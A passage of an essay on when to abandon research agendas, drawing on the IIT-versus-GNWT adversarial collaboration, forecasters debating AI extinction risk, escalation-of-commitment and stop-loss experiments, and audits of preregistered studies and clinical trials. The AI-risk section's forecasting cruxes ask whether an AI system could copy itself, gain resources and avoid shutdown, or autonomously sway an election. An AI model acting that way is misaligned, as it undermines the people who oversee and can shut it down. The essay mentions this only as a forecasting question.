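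| Question | Prediction under IIT | Prediction under GNWT | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what a person sees? | Mainly at the back, and adding data from the front does not help | The front must hold it too | The back held both the kind of image and the way it faced. The front held the kind of image, but signs of orientation there were weak and appeared only in MEG |
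| What happens while an image stays on the screen? | Activity at the back continues as long as the image does | The front ignites when the image appears and again when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration. None of 655 at the front showed both bursts |
| Which areas synchronise? | Early visual areas and areas specialised for faces or objects, throughout | The specialised areas and the front, briefly | Synchrony at the back was brief. The link to the front was missing on the preregistered measure but present on an exploratory one |

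Ferrante and colleagues thought the most direct challenge to IIT was the lack of sustained synchrony at the back of the brain. For GNWT, they thought it was the missing ignition when an image disappeared. Weak instruments probably don't explain the GNWT failure, because the same analysis found the two-burst pattern in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, and the front responded strongly when the images first appeared. IIT's defenders could more plausibly blame the measurements, because only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

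The consortium had expected theorists to explain away bad results, and it explicitly adopted Lakatos's approach. It acknowledged that it could test only what each theory implied about the brain, so after a bad result theorists could change the brain regions they had specified and keep the mathematical or computational core. Its criteria were also lenient, since for several predictions a theory could avoid a fail by succeeding with one feature of the images. The consortium gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

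IIT's proponents responded that the results supported their main claim, that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. They thought sparse electrodes quite possibly explained the missing synchrony, and suggested that it might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. They also objected that the team had selected electrodes more loosely than the preregistered plan required. These responses all change the protective belt. Lakatos would have asked whether they lead to new predictions that can fail. To some extent they do, since the proponents pointed to animal experiments with denser recordings as a way to settle the matter.

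*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that GNWT's proponents have also published their own interpretation of the data. That paper attributes the failed predictions more to the measurements than to the theories, partly because other theories share some of those predictions. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report from a different adversarial collaboration, describes a related problem. When organisers want every theory to make a prediction about the same experiment, some theorists have to add auxiliary assumptions to get one. The resulting prediction is either one they have little confidence in or one that concerns only a side issue.

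People outside the collaboration raised the same objection to IIT's successes. In 2023, after the consortium announced its first results, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience, partly because they saw little logical connection between the theory's core and its successful predictions. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes this period as a low point in an often acrimonious debate. Whether a prediction succeeds or fails, the result is weak evidence about the theory unless both sides agree that the prediction follows from it.

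In 1998, Koch, one of the participants, bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that scientists would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* recounts how he admitted defeat in 2023, with the Cogitate results in support. Koch handed over the wine, but losing the bet did not oblige him to stop working on IIT. He and Tononi have since joined Lionel Naccache, a GNWT proponent, and others on a further test of the two theories, this time in monkeys and mice. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the test.

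### How often do rivals change their minds?

The theorists' reactions were fairly typical. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports the views of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent said that they or their rivals had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said that nobody had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Five complained that the other side had not changed its beliefs enough, and none said that the results favoured the other side.

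That could be motivated reasoning, but it could also mean that few of the projects had a clear loser. One neutral arbiter had never seen anyone completely change their mind, and thought the results so far had not called for it. Still, 27 of the 29 respondents said they would do it again, and most rated the work above their other research. The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, because it includes only people whose projects reached publication or came close, and people who did well may have been more willing to respond. The projects seem to have led rivals to run better experiments and make narrower claims, but hardly anyone gave up a theory.

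### Forecasters on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a question that no experiment can settle soon. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which recruited two groups of eleven people in spring 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts in relevant fields. The members of the concerned group were all experts, referred by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

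The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in which sceptics and concerned participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

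The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most would have an answer by 2030. For each crux, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer were "yes". The researchers then calculated what each person's risk estimate would have to be after a "no". The table gives the median estimates for four cruxes.

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
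|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the evaluator METR, or a similar group, find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers say that their estimate of the risk has halved? | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
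| Will there be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who have studied it carefully accept? | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question about METR comes close to a complete criterion, with an observable, a deadline and an outside judge. It was also the best of the cruxes at bringing the two sides together. But a "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate only to 1 per cent and leave the median concerned participant's at 25 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, a reduction of roughly 5 per cent.

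This is partly because a consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who now says 0.1 per cent can therefore expect at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching 1 per cent, because 0.10 × 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. People with extreme views cannot consistently expect to change them much. They should still say what would change them, and the sceptics did name such events. They said that an AI system autonomously influencing a democratic election would raise their estimate at least tenfold, although they gave this less than a 1 per cent chance of happening by 2030.

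The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group would respond strongly to alignment researchers, whose opinions made no difference to the median sceptic. The sceptics would respond most to other superforecasters. Relying on trusted people is reasonable if they tend to change their minds only after seeing good evidence. But as a criterion for abandoning an agenda, it specifies whose judgement to follow without specifying what evidence should change that judgement. If everyone in a field adopted it, each person would wait for someone else to change their mind first.

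Most of the questions remain open until 2030, so it is too early to say which group's forecasts were better. A journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*. The institute has scored some early questions from its separate 2022 tournament, and found in September 2025 that superforecasters and AI experts had both underestimated how fast AI would improve. This doesn't show which group is right about catastrophe, because the two had often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about extinction.

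The participants may also have been poor at predicting their own reactions. After considering the question for about ten minutes, the concerned group gave a median answer that two deadly AI-caused incidents of increasing size by 2030 would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37 per cent. After an hour on a version of the same question, their median answer was that such incidents would lower the risk to 17 per cent. Concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. But six of the eleven lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers had begun to pay attention to AI risk.

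## Do people stop when their own rule tells them to?

A research group can misjudge how it will react to a missed milestone, just as forecasters can misjudge how they will react to news about AI risk. In the example of the 100 agendas, every group was assumed to obey its own rule. Psychologists and economists have tested whether managers, traders and paid volunteers obey theirs.

### How strong is the pull to carry on?

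Research on escalation of commitment began with a role-playing experiment by Barry Staw (1976). About 240 participants imagined that a struggling company had $10 million to put into one of its two product lines. Some chose the line themselves, while others read that somebody else had chosen it. They then saw five more years of results, in which the chosen line had either recovered or kept losing money. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two lines. Participants gave far more to a failing line if they had chosen it themselves.

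Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, put the same story, translated into Polish, to 365 people and found no such effect. Participants gave somewhat more to whichever line was doing well, regardless of who had picked it. The sample gave the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. However, Staw had asked the people who made the first choice to justify it briefly, and Białek and colleagues left that step out. If people escalate because they have defended a choice, leaving it out could explain the null result. Research leaders, who defend their agendas in grant applications and talks, would then be more prone to escalate than the Polish volunteers.

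Other attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have also had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled earlier studies from a field then more than 35 years old to find out what makes escalation more likely. Pooling can overstate an effect if researchers leave their null results unpublished, so the failed replications deserve some weight.

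Experiments with real rewards suggest that a minority of people show a sunk-cost effect, sticking with something because of effort or money they cannot get back. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) had participants work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a strictly better one. Twenty-three per cent kept the worse ticket. Attachment to something they already owned explained only about a third of this, and the rest looks like a sunk-cost effect.

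Stopping may be harder in work that resembles research. Schmidt (1996) took 285 business people through three successive reviews of a failing new product. They were generally more willing to continue when they were personally responsible for the product or when it was highly innovative. Their commitment usually fell from one review to the next, but both factors mattered as much at the last review as at the first. Both also apply to people who founded a novel research agenda.

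### Who should write the rule?

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people respond to bad news about a project. One of the three most effective was to set a minimum target in advance and change policy if the project missed it. Another was to make failure less threatening to the person deciding. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study. It tested a different remedy, making people accountable for how they decide or for how things turn out, and failed. The entry lists no attempt to replicate the finding on minimum targets.

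Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran experiments in which senior executives decided whether to withdraw a failing new product. The executives were strongly biased towards keeping it, so the researchers tried five remedies. Better information made little difference, and executives who committed at launch to their own decision rules did not do much better. The most effective remedies were committing at launch to a predetermined rule and having a new person make the decision.

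That result favours rules that come from outside, but *The effects of hurdle rates on the level of escalation of commitment* (Cheng et al., 2003) found the opposite. A hurdle rate is the minimum return a project must offer to receive funding. Managers who set their own hurdle rate escalated their commitment significantly less. A rate set by the organisation did not reduce escalation, which the researchers had not expected.

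The two findings may be compatible. A hurdle rate is a single number, so a manager who sets one decides only how demanding it will be. Cheng's managers set theirs above the average return on the investments they already held. An executive who writes a whole decision rule has more chances to leave it loose. If so, the form and strictness of a rule matter more than who wrote it. A funder could fix the form of the criterion, let the research team propose the number, and reject a number that is too easy to meet. In the interpretability contest, for example, the funder would set the design and scoring, and the group would propose how large a lead it needs. This explanation is a conjecture, because neither study tested this combination and the two used different tasks.

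The evidence for bringing in someone new is also less solid than it looks. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists a mixed result for Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), who tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. Newcomers can be swayed by what other people have invested. Białek and colleagues mention research in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had spent time and money on it. A judge who admires the researchers, or sits on the board that first funded them, could be similarly reluctant to drop an agenda.

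People may also escalate less after someone publicly announces a limit on resources, according to earlier research cited in *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal* (Lee, Keil and Kasi, 2012).

### Loss limits

Traders face the same problem many times a week, which makes them easier to study than executives. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) analysed the records of 187,521 customers of an online brokerage, who opened about 15.6 million positions between 2013 and 2015. Most were bets on exchange rates, made largely with borrowed money. The brokerage required every position to have a loss limit and a gain limit, and its software closed the position if the price reached either one. Until then, the trader could move the limits or close the position by hand.

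Forty-six per cent of traders typically set the loss limit closer to the purchase price than the gain limit, planning to sell losers early and hold winners longer. Thirty-two per cent did the reverse. But the most common action on a losing position was to move the loss limit further away, and on a winning position it was to sell before the price reached the gain limit. Allowing for borrowing, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit and closed with a loss limit 5.5 points larger than its gain limit.

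A trader who moves a limit may have learned something about the currency. To rule that out, Heimer and colleagues gave online participants $13 and up to 26 chances to bet 50 cents on the equivalent of a fair coin toss. Past tosses could not help predict future ones, and no strategy could change the expected winnings. One group of 99 first set limits they could not change. On average, those who went on to bet planned to stop after winning about $8 or losing about $4.20. Another 99 people decided round by round, and they were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it.

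Heimer and colleagues explain the reversal with prospect theory, a psychological model of choice under risk. Suppose there are two bets of $1 each. Someone who plans to quit after losing the first has a half chance of losing $1, a quarter chance of breaking even and a quarter chance of winning $2. People tend to give too much weight to small chances of a large prize, as with a lottery ticket, so this plan appeals to them. But after they lose the first bet, the second offers equal chances of getting back to zero or ending $2 down, and people often take risks to wipe out a loss. A team that has missed a milestone may see another year of funding as a similar chance to break even.

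In a follow-up, 149 participants set their limits and then learned whether these were binding. Of those who reached a non-binding limit, 80.7 per cent carried on betting. This figure comes from a small group and includes people who passed their gain limit, so it is only a rough measure of how often people chase losses. Participants were also about as willing to start betting with non-binding limits as with binding ones, which Heimer and colleagues call an "illusion of commitment".

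Suppose the groups running the 100 agendas ignore the rule after 80.7 per cent of their misses, chosen at random. The average return per agenda is then about 0.54 units, only slightly above the 0.50 they would earn without a rule. A weaker agenda, with a 0.16 chance of being productive, would lose 0.20 units on average without a rule, so a sensible funder would turn it down. With the same milestone and a rule that the group obeys, it would gain 0.28, so the funder would accept it. If the group then ignored the rule as often as those participants did, the agenda would lose 0.11. A funder who wrongly expects groups to obey their rules can therefore end up worse off than one who never considered a rule, because it accepts agendas it would otherwise have rejected.

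### Automatic rules and fresh decisions

Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017), in *The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect*, tested whether automatic sell orders or reminders reduce the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to sell assets that have risen and hold on to those that have fallen. In a laboratory market, some investors could set limits at which the computer would sell for them. Others were reminded of their selling plan when an asset reached a limit, but had to sell it themselves. Only the automatic orders significantly reduced the disposition effect. This gives a funder little reason to rely on reminders, though a non-significant result doesn't prove they are useless.

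| Setting | Who carries out the rule? | Can the person change it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss bets with binding limits (Heimer and colleagues) | The software | No | Betting always ended at the limit |
| Laboratory market with automatic orders (Fischbacher and colleagues) | The software | Yes | Investors sold more of their losing assets |
| Brokerage accounts (Heimer and colleagues) | The software | Yes, until the price reaches the limit | Traders with losing positions most often moved the loss limit away |
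| Laboratory market with reminders (Fischbacher and colleagues) | The investor | The investor decides at the limit | No significant reduction in the disposition effect |
| Coin-toss bets with non-binding limits (Heimer and colleagues) | The participant | The participant decides at the limit | 80.7 per cent of those who reached a limit carried on |

An automatic order sells the losing asset unless the investor intervenes, whereas an investor who only gets a reminder keeps the asset until they choose to sell. This may be why automatic orders helped in the laboratory even though investors could change them.

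The brokerage records show that this protection is incomplete, since traders could see a loss coming and move the limit before it took effect. But they don't show that automatic limits are useless. Every customer had to set them, so there was no group without limits for comparison, and 46 per cent of positions closed with their limits unchanged.

Research groups can also foresee losses. If a trial run went badly, the interpretability group would have a year to loosen its criterion before the contest. It would need the judges' consent, which is some protection, especially if the judges have not seen the trial results.

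A revision trigger works much like a reminder if the people who set it also carry out the review. Heimer and colleagues make this point about a European rule that requires financial firms to warn clients whose portfolios have lost 10 per cent of their value since the start of the quarter. Their untested prediction is that most investors will ignore the warning, and some will take more risk beforehand because they think the warning will protect them.

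### From coin tosses to research teams

The experiments can suggest which rules people are likely to break, but the 80.7 per cent figure is not a good estimate of how often research teams would wrongly override a stopping rule. A participant who carries on after losing a coin toss has learned nothing that could justify changing the plan, but a research team learns a great deal between writing a criterion and missing it, and some of that may be a good reason to continue.

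A safety agenda also runs for years, whereas half of the brokerage positions closed within 3.6 hours and the role-playing studies compressed years of results into a few pages. Over several years a team's membership changes, so the person who reads the milestone report may not be the one who wrote the criterion, which could weaken the urge to continue. But researchers risk their jobs and reputations, while participants in an experiment risk a few dollars at most, and those higher stakes should strengthen the urge.

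Escalation researchers have often relied on students, and nearly 70 per cent of Białek's sample were between 18 and 26. But experience doesn't seem to prevent escalation, since Boulding's senior executives showed a strong bias. Experience may even make some managers harder to predict. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that a past mistake affects later escalation, and that the effect depends on whether the manager had kept a failing project or dropped a promising one.

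Automatic execution is the hardest part of a trading rule to transfer to a research agenda. A brokerage can sell a currency position instantly because the price is unambiguous and a buyer is waiting. No software can tell whether an interpretability method has worked, and if the agenda is dropped, somebody has to find new roles for the staff. The nearest equivalent is a grant that ends unless outside judges certify that the team met its milestone.

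When people have to make a fresh decision, the wording of the question may matter. In another experiment, with 160 participants, Heimer and colleagues changed only the question they asked after the first bet. Instead of asking people whether they wanted to bet again, they asked for the most each person would be willing to lose or gain in total, counting the first result. Even those who had just lost set a limit for gains that was on average 2.36 times their limit for losses, so they again planned to stop sooner when losing. A review panel could similarly ask a team how much it would spend in total, including what it has already spent, before giving up.

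## Do scientists keep to the plans they register?

Researchers who preregister a study leave a dated public copy of their plan, unlike traders, who can move a loss limit without anyone noticing. Several teams have compared these plans with what the researchers later published. Their audits show how skilled people treat commitments they wrote themselves, about work they care about. Keeping to such a plan should be easier than obeying an abandonment criterion, because it only obliges researchers to run and report a study in a certain way, not to give up a line of work if the result disappoints.

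### What registration is meant to prevent

Every study leaves choices open, such as how many people to recruit, which odd results to exclude and which statistical test to run. Researchers who make these choices after seeing the data can steer them, knowingly or not, towards the result they hoped for. A result is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. A researcher who tests for an effect that doesn't exist has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. With k independent such tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 14 per cent for three tests and 40 per cent for ten. If the researcher publishes only the test that worked, readers will think the risk was still 5 per cent.

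This is one form of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. Another is to keep checking the data and stop collecting when the result looks good. Researchers can also invent a hypothesis to fit their results and present it as a prediction. They can still do all of this after preregistering, but a reader who has the plan can see what changed.

Binney et al. (2025) distinguish three ways to register a plan. Researchers can upload it to an online repository, which is the lightest form, publish it as a separate peer-reviewed paper, or submit it to a journal as a registered report, which is the strongest. Reviewers of a registered report see the plan while the researchers can still fix flaws in the design. Once the study is complete, reviewers check only whether the researchers did what they had agreed to do and interpreted the results responsibly. Because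 the journal has already promised to publish the study, the format also counters publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more easily than negative ones. By June 2021, 295 journals had adopted the format, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021).

### How often do papers depart from their plans?

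*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined every article that *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Authors earned the badge by posting a plan, which nobody reviewed. The 23 articles had 38 plans, but Claesen and colleagues had to set eleven aside. For four, they could not confidently tell which document was the final plan. The other seven lacked basic details, and six of those did not describe any statistical analysis.

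They compared the remaining 27 plans with the published studies on six points: the hypothesis, the variables, the sample size, the rules for excluding data, the procedure and the analysis. Two studies followed their plans on every point, and in a third the authors disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that the authors did not fully disclose, and in nine of these the authors disclosed none.

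Undisclosed departures were most common in the analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies). *The potential of preregistration in psychology* also found mismatches mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion rules. These choices can turn a null result into a positive one, although many of the departures were harmless. For example, one team planned to stop at 80 children, recruited an extra child by mistake and said so in the paper.

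Claesen and colleagues sent their assessments to the 23 corresponding authors, and 19 replied. Some had changed an analysis because a reviewer suggested it. Others had left out details they thought too obvious to mention, such as removing duplicate entries from the same internet address. After reading the replies, Claesen and colleagues changed 14 of their 162 ratings. They did not try to determine whether any departure affected a study's conclusions.

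When a plan was vague, they also decided unclear cases in the team's favor, so teams with vague plans were less likely to be found to have broken them. The same would be true of abandonment criteria. A laboratory could have a perfect record of keeping its criteria because none was specific enough to bind it.

The badge was new when those studies appeared, and practice may have improved since. A more recent audit, *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)* by Clayson, Carbine and colleagues, covers research that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. EEG researchers process their recordings in many steps, so they have many choices to make. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, the team found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports, of which 92 had led to published papers. Only 15 of the 92, or 16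 per cent, followed their plans fully. On average, papers matched 60 per cent of what the researchers had registered. Clayson thinks that busy researchers don't bother to report small changes they expect to make no difference, and he doesn't suspect fraud. He adds that nobody really knows how much many of these changes matter.

The other 293 studies may be a bigger concern. Some are probably still in progress, but researchers can also avoid being held to a plan by never publishing the study. Emily Jones, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the audit, told The Transmitter that researchers with a null result should record it on the registration even if they don't write a full paper.

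*Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy* (Rubin, 2025) brings together audits from psychology, neuroscience, exercise trials for cancer patients, gambling research and clinical trials. On average, about three-quarters of the registered studies departed from their plans at least once. The rate varies even within psychology, from 59 per cent in an audit of 98 studies to the 93 per cent that Claesen and colleagues found. Most of these figures count disclosed and undisclosed departures together, so they are a better measure of how often plans change than of how often researchers hide the changes.

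### Switched outcomes in medical trials

Medicine has had public trial registries since 2000, and several countries legally require researchers to register trials. Before a trial starts, the researchers must name its primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment, along with any secondary outcomes. Without this rule, they could measure twenty things and report only the few that made the treatment look good.

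*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023) pooled audits from 89 articles, nearly all about clinical research. It estimated that 29 to 37 per cent of studies had at least one mismatch in a primary outcome (based on 6,314 studies), and 50 to 75 per cent had at least one in a secondary outcome (based on 1,436 studies). The group had wanted to count only undisclosed changes to plans registered in advance, but many of the audits did not separate these from other mismatches. The audits also varied so widely that a new one could plausibly find a mismatch in primary outcomes in 10 to 68 per cent of studies.

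Only one of the 89 articles, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), reported an attempt to correct the papers it criticised. The team checked every trial published over six weeks in late 2015 in five leading medical journals, all listed as endorsing CONSORT, the guideline on reporting trials. CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes after a trial has begun if they declare and explain the change in the paper, so the team counted declared changes as correct reporting. Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. The team wrote to the journal about each of these trials, describing the discrepancies without guessing at motives.

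| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

Across all the trials, papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the researchers had not declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. The *New England Journal of Medicine* did best on primary outcomes but published fewer than half of the planned secondary ones.

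Its editors said they had no space for every secondary outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unplanned outcomes in the same papers. They added that any interested reader could compare a paper with its protocol and registration. That comparison took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial. The journal also said that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. *JAMA*'s editors saw inaccurate registrations as more a problem for the people who run the registries. The *BMJ* issued a formal correction to one trial.

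The editors of *Annals* had more substantial objections. They had learned from experience that planned outcomes can be poor, and wrote that although prespecification is important, "it is not an altar at which to worship". But the complaint was that researchers had not told readers about changes. Nobody had challenged their freedom to replace a poor outcome, which CONSORT already allows. The editors also thought registry entries less reliable than full protocols, because researchers may not update the registry when their plans change. Goldacre and colleagues did use a protocol from before the trial wherever one was public, but that was the case for only 29 of the 67 trials and none of those in *Annals*.

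Twenty research teams replied to the 23 published letters, as Goldacre and colleagues describe in a companion paper. Some replied that trials are hard work or that other issues matter more. One team made the better argument that it had published its analysis plan before it learned which patients had received which treatment, and had followed the plan exactly. A change made at that stage cannot be tailored to the difference between the groups, so the team's timing was fairly good. But its disclosure was poor, because its public records contained several conflicting lists of outcomes and the paper did not explain the changes.

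Undeclared switching matters more if it favours certain results. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of earlier audits, eight of which examined the direction of the changes. Switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they could not see every outcome researchers had measured.

Most of the correction letters in medicine went unpublished, even though there was a public plan, a written standard and a journal that had endorsed it. Giving reviewers more information may not be enough either. The TARG group mentions a later trial in which journals sent peer reviewers details of a study's registration, and this did not reduce discrepancies. An abandonment criterion posted on a public website would probably fare no better if nobody was required to check it, so it needs a judge whose job includes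 checking whether researchers kept to it.

### Does registration improve research anyway?

Researchers could break their plans often and still do better work than they would have done without them. Evidence for this comes from registered reports. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported it in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports.

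Psychologists are unlikely to be right 96 per cent of the time, so much of the gap probably comes from unpublished negative results and from analyses that researchers adjusted until they supported the hypothesis. The format may not explain the whole gap. Researchers who know that a journal will publish whatever they find are freer to test riskier ideas, and people who choose registered reports may be more careful to begin with.

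Registered reports also seem to be of higher quality. The psychologist Courtney Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers, half by the same lead authors and half on similar topics in the same journals. Reviewers read the introduction and methods and rated the rigour of the design before seeing the results. According to the Center for Open Science, registered reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria, with a large advantage for rigour and overall quality but a slight one for novelty. The center promotes the format and some of its staff worked on the study, though they acknowledged that papers were not randomly assigned to a format.

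Preregistration without peer review has a weaker record. In 193 preregistered psychology studies, 69 per cent of results were positive, compared with 68 per cent in 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, though, with a median of 216 participants against 116. Writing a plan may lead researchers to design a stronger study even if it doesn't stop them from favouring positive results.

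The level of detail in a plan also matters. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) studied randomised trials in economics, where researchers can register a study with only a short description or add a full pre-analysis plan. They found that registration alone made no meaningful difference to signs of p-hacking, but studies with a complete analysis plan showed fewer. A registry entry without an analysis plan resembles the promise to stop "if interpretability does not pan out", because it is dated but makes few commitments specific enough to break.

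Even advocates of registration have failed to keep to its rules. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on four laboratories that had tried to replicate one another's new findings. Most of the findings held up, and the authors credited practices such as large samples and preregistration. Critics then compared this claim with the project's records. The laboratories had preregistered the individual experiments but not the analysis behind the main claim about replicability, although the authors had stated that they had. The project had set out to study why effects seem to shrink when researchers repeat an experiment. The journal retracted the paper in 2024. The authors accepted that the statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed other criticisms.

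The individual findings may well be as solid as the authors thought, but their plans for each experiment didn't cover the conclusion they drew from all of them together. A safety agenda could have the same gap if its researchers preregistered every experiment but never said what pattern of results would count against the agenda.

### "A plan, not a prison"

Advocates of preregistration often describe it as "a plan, not a prison". Claesen and colleagues agree that researchers should sometimes depart from a plan, because following a flawed one would make the study worse. They criticized how researchers disclosed these departures. On this view, the audits show bad reporting, and a high rate of departures is not alarming in itself.

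Rubin argues that letting researchers depart from their registered plans undermines much of what preregistration is for. He starts from the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea that a test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably have failed it. To judge a test's severity, readers need to know how often the whole procedure would produce false positives if researchers repeated it many times.

Suppose a team plans to compare two groups with Student's t-test, which assumes that results are equally spread out in both groups. The data violate that assumption, so the team sensibly switches to Welch's t-test, which doesn't need it. Different data might have led to a different change. Nobody can list all the tests that the team might have used, so k in the formula for false positives is unknown, and so is the error rate. Rubin concludes that the plan doesn't help readers judge the severity of the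 test. This applies even to a team that followed its plan exactly but would have departed from it if the data had looked different.

In the paper on deviations described earlier, Lakens proposes that readers consider which other analyses would have been defensible and whether the conclusion holds under them. Rubin replies that this considers only the data the team collected, while Mayo's standard concerns all the data the team might have collected.

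Rubin is right that a flexible plan doesn't give an exact error rate, but the rate may rise less than he suggests. The formula describes someone who runs k tests and claims success if any of them is significant. The team in his example bases its conclusion on one test, chosen because of how spread out the data are. Its false positive rate rises only if the reasons for switching tests tend to coincide with a favourable result. Readers who have the plan can at least see that the team switched and ask what Student's t-test would have shown.

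A team can also answer much of the objection by writing foreseeable changes into the plan. For example, the plan can set the rule "Use Welch's test if the spreads differ" in advance. An abandonment criterion can similarly name the events that would justify a new threshold, so the team has fewer changes to argue about later.

Rubin also worries that people who have registered a plan may become attached to it and ignore good criticism. This resembles escalation of commitment, except that people are attached to a plan rather than a project. He argues that preregistration does not make a test more severe in Popper's sense. In that sense, severity depends on how unlikely the predicted result was given existing knowledge, regardless of how the researcher came to predict it.

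Claesen and colleagues advise researchers to link to a single final version of the plan and say when data collection began. Researchers should also list every departure in the main text or in a document linked from it, explain each one, and consider reporting both the planned and the revised analysis. If the interpretability group decided after its contest that near misses should count as finds, it would publish the score both ways. If the lead was nine under the new scoring and four under the old, readers could see that the verdict depended on the change. Claesen and colleagues also call for reviewers to compare papers with plans and for a common standard for which departures are too trivial to report.

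### Preregistration in AI research

Machine learning researchers have been slow to take up preregistration, and most of their work still appears without a registered plan. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 where reviewers assessed proposals before the experiments were run. Adoption can be slow even where the case for preregistration is well known. In one branch of EEG research, *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity* found that the share of studies that preregistered their data processing plans rose from 3 per cent in 2020 to 15 per cent in 2025.

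AI experiments suit preregistration in one respect, because researchers can write the whole plan as code. Rubin mentions a proposal that registered plans include a program to analyse the data and evaluate the result automatically. Psychologists would have to write such a program, but AI researchers already run most of their experiments with software. If they deposited the scoring code in advance, others could quickly check whether they had changed it.

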